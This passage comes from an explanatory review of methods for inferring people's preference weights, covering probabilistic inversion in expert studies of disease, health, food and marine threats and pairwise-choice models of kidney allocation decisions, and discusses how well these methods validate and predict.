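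Guessing is a plausible explanation for the low agreement, but experts with firm and different weights would also disagree, and the method is meant to find such differences. Four of the seven diseases had also appeared in the fifth group. Checking whether each expert ranked those four in the same order both times would have been a better test for guessing than comparing her answers with her colleagues'.

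The linear model fitted well within one group. For the second group, it reproduced all 35 percentages to within a few hundredths. When Kurowicka and colleagues fitted five groups together, using 53 percentages, some errors reached about 0.2, which is equivalent to misplacing two of the 11 experts. They attributed these errors to the number of constraints and the limits of their computing.

The fitted weights also depended on which diseases the experts had ranked. Fitting the second group alone gave average coefficients of 0.61 for public perception of the risk and 0.59 for speed of spread among animals. In the fit to all five groups, these fell to 0.20 and 0.22, and the coefficient for economic damage to people was highest, at 0.62. Weights shifted similarly in the health and food studies. Pain was the most important criterion in most of the separate groups of health states, but self-care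 was most important when Neslo fitted the groups together. In the food study, solubility had 5% of the weight when experts picked out safe products and 10% when they picked out risky ones.

One explanation is that people apply different standards to severe and mild cases, which a single weighted sum can't represent. Another is that seven diseases are too few to determine nine coefficients closely, so very different averages fit almost equally well. An analyst could check by using the weights from one group to predict the rankings in another. If they predict well, the difference in averages may mean little.

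### Predicting the rankings left out

For the marine threats, Neslo fitted the weights to the experts' first four places and used them to predict the fifth. He judged the results reasonably good. Across the 17 threats for which he lists both figures, the correlation between the predicted and actual shares of experts ranking each threat fifth is about 0.6. The experts' most common choice for fifth place was direct human impact, such as trampling, which 17% chose and the model predicted 23% would choose. The model also predicted 23% for shipwrecks, but only 3% of the experts ranked them fifth.

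The diseases study compared several ways of leaving percentages out, using the second group:

| Percentages used in the fit | Number | Error of scores | Error of fitting | Error of validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except fourth places | 30 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Top two and bottom two places | 20 | 0.50 | 2.03 | 2.10 |
| Top and bottom places only | 9 | 0.56 | 3.53 | 3.61 |
| Placings given by at least three experts | 10 | 0.54 | 1.63 | 1.69 |

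Kurowicka and colleagues write that the last option performs best on all three measures, but in their table, leaving out only the fourth places gives smaller errors on every measure. That option hardly tests prediction, though, because every expert gives each disease a place, so the fourth-place shares follow from the others by subtraction. The last option does achieve a fairly low error with only ten percentages. The errors are also puzzlingly large, since a root mean square difference between probabilities cannot exceed 1.

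Subtraction probably helped in the health study as well. When Neslo fitted the placings that at least five of the 13 people had given, the predictions for rarer placings were widely scattered. Fitting the rarer placings gave much better predictions of the common ones. But if the data already include the three people who did not put a state last, it is easy to predict that the other ten did.

Neslo also averaged the predictions for placings with the same observed share, which made the results look better. Averaging can hide large errors. For example, if two placings each received 10% and the predictions were 0% and 20%, the average prediction would match the observed share exactly.

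### New experts and new products

The food study is the only one of the four to reach level 5. At a workshop in May 2010, three groups of experts invented new products, scored them on the ten criteria and recorded whether they considered each one safe. Neslo then calculated safety scores from the earlier experts' weights, and the groups said whether the order of the scores matched their own.

The best of several fitted versions of the model placed 9 of 12 products correctly, compared with 6 for equal weights. Some of this advantage may be luck, because the best of several results was chosen. Even a single set of 12 placings, each with an independent 50% chance of being right, would have 9 or more right about 7% of the time. The model sometimes marked safe products as unsafe but never the reverse, which is the better kind of error for a screening tool. Its scores for the new products were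 close together, probably because the experts had considered features that the ten criteria leave out.

### Choices between kidney patients

A model that matches a group's percentages may still fail to predict any one person's answers. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tested individual predictions using choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They trained a separate model for each person on 70% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. Their own two-stage model first transforms each feature, for example by treating any number of dependents above zero as the same, and then adds up the results.

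| Model | 15 people, four features | 40 people, five features | Five simulated judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

Weighted sums therefore predict real people's choices about as well as the more elaborate model. But people's answers also change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 404 people who each completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons, with six comparisons repeated twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when the comparison involved many trade-offs. Even a model that knew everyone's usual answers would be wrong that often on the repeated questions.

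With a separate Bradley-Terry neural network for each person, held-out error was 16 percentage points higher for people with unstable answers and unstable fitted models than for people with stable answers and stable models. In three of four tests, the unstable group's error also rose with the number of questions since training. Purely random mistakes would not produce this rise, so some of these people's weights or rules had probably changed.

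The stable participants also changed, relying more and more on their most important feature. They may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, so an analyst can't tell from accuracy whether to trust the earlier or the later weights more.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong rule

People may not reason by weighted sums, even when weighted sums predict their choices. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, a 2025 interview study, asked lay people how kidneys should be allocated. According to Cousins and colleagues' summary, some participants cared only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and some counted the features in each patient's favour.

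For one simulated judge, such a difference had little effect on accuracy. The judge gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. It then adds a random error to the difference between the patients' scores. A weighted sum predicted 74% of its choices and the two-stage model 76%. Yet the weighted sum counts a fourth child as much as the first, so an allocation policy based on it would favour large families, even though the judge gives no weight to a fourth child.

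The low accuracy of both models is not evidence against them either, because even the exact rule would often predict the wrong answer. With this much random error, an option that leads by one point is chosen only 84% of the time.

Comparisons between two patients can also fail to show what someone wants from a policy. A person might favour the younger patient in every pair and still reject a rule under which no older patient ever receives a kidney. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) proves that some concerns about a rule as a whole cannot be detected from such comparisons, even by an analyst who knows they may exist. A model could then predict every new pair correctly and still recommend a policy the person opposes.

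One response is to have people compare whole policies. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each policy with six numbers, including average years of life gained and the transplant rate among socioeconomically disadvantaged patients. Someone who cares about fair access can then express that preference directly.

### Choosing a test that separates the methods

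Whether a test can expose wrong weights depends on the new questions. For plans A, B and C, probabilistic inversion and the Bradley-Terry model with one shared weight both reproduce the original survey exactly. Their predictions for two new plans are:

| Share preferring A to a plan scoring | Probabilistic inversion, uniform start | Bradley-Terry, one shared weight |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.8) | 46% | 45% |
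| (0.8, 0.8) | 22.5% | 35% |

With 100 respondents, the sampling error is about five percentage points, so the first question could not distinguish between the two models. Both would appear to predict well, although they describe very different populations. The second question would probably show that at least one of them is wrong.

None of these studies runs all three methods on the same data. Cousins and colleagues compare only models of pairwise choice, and the Shanghai test of inverse reinforcement learning used simulated drivers. Adding inverse reinforcement learning to the kidney comparisons would reveal little, because its maximum-entropy version is the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options and a single decision. A more informative study would have the same people compare finished outcomes and make sequences of decisions, then test each method's weights on new tasks of both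 kinds.
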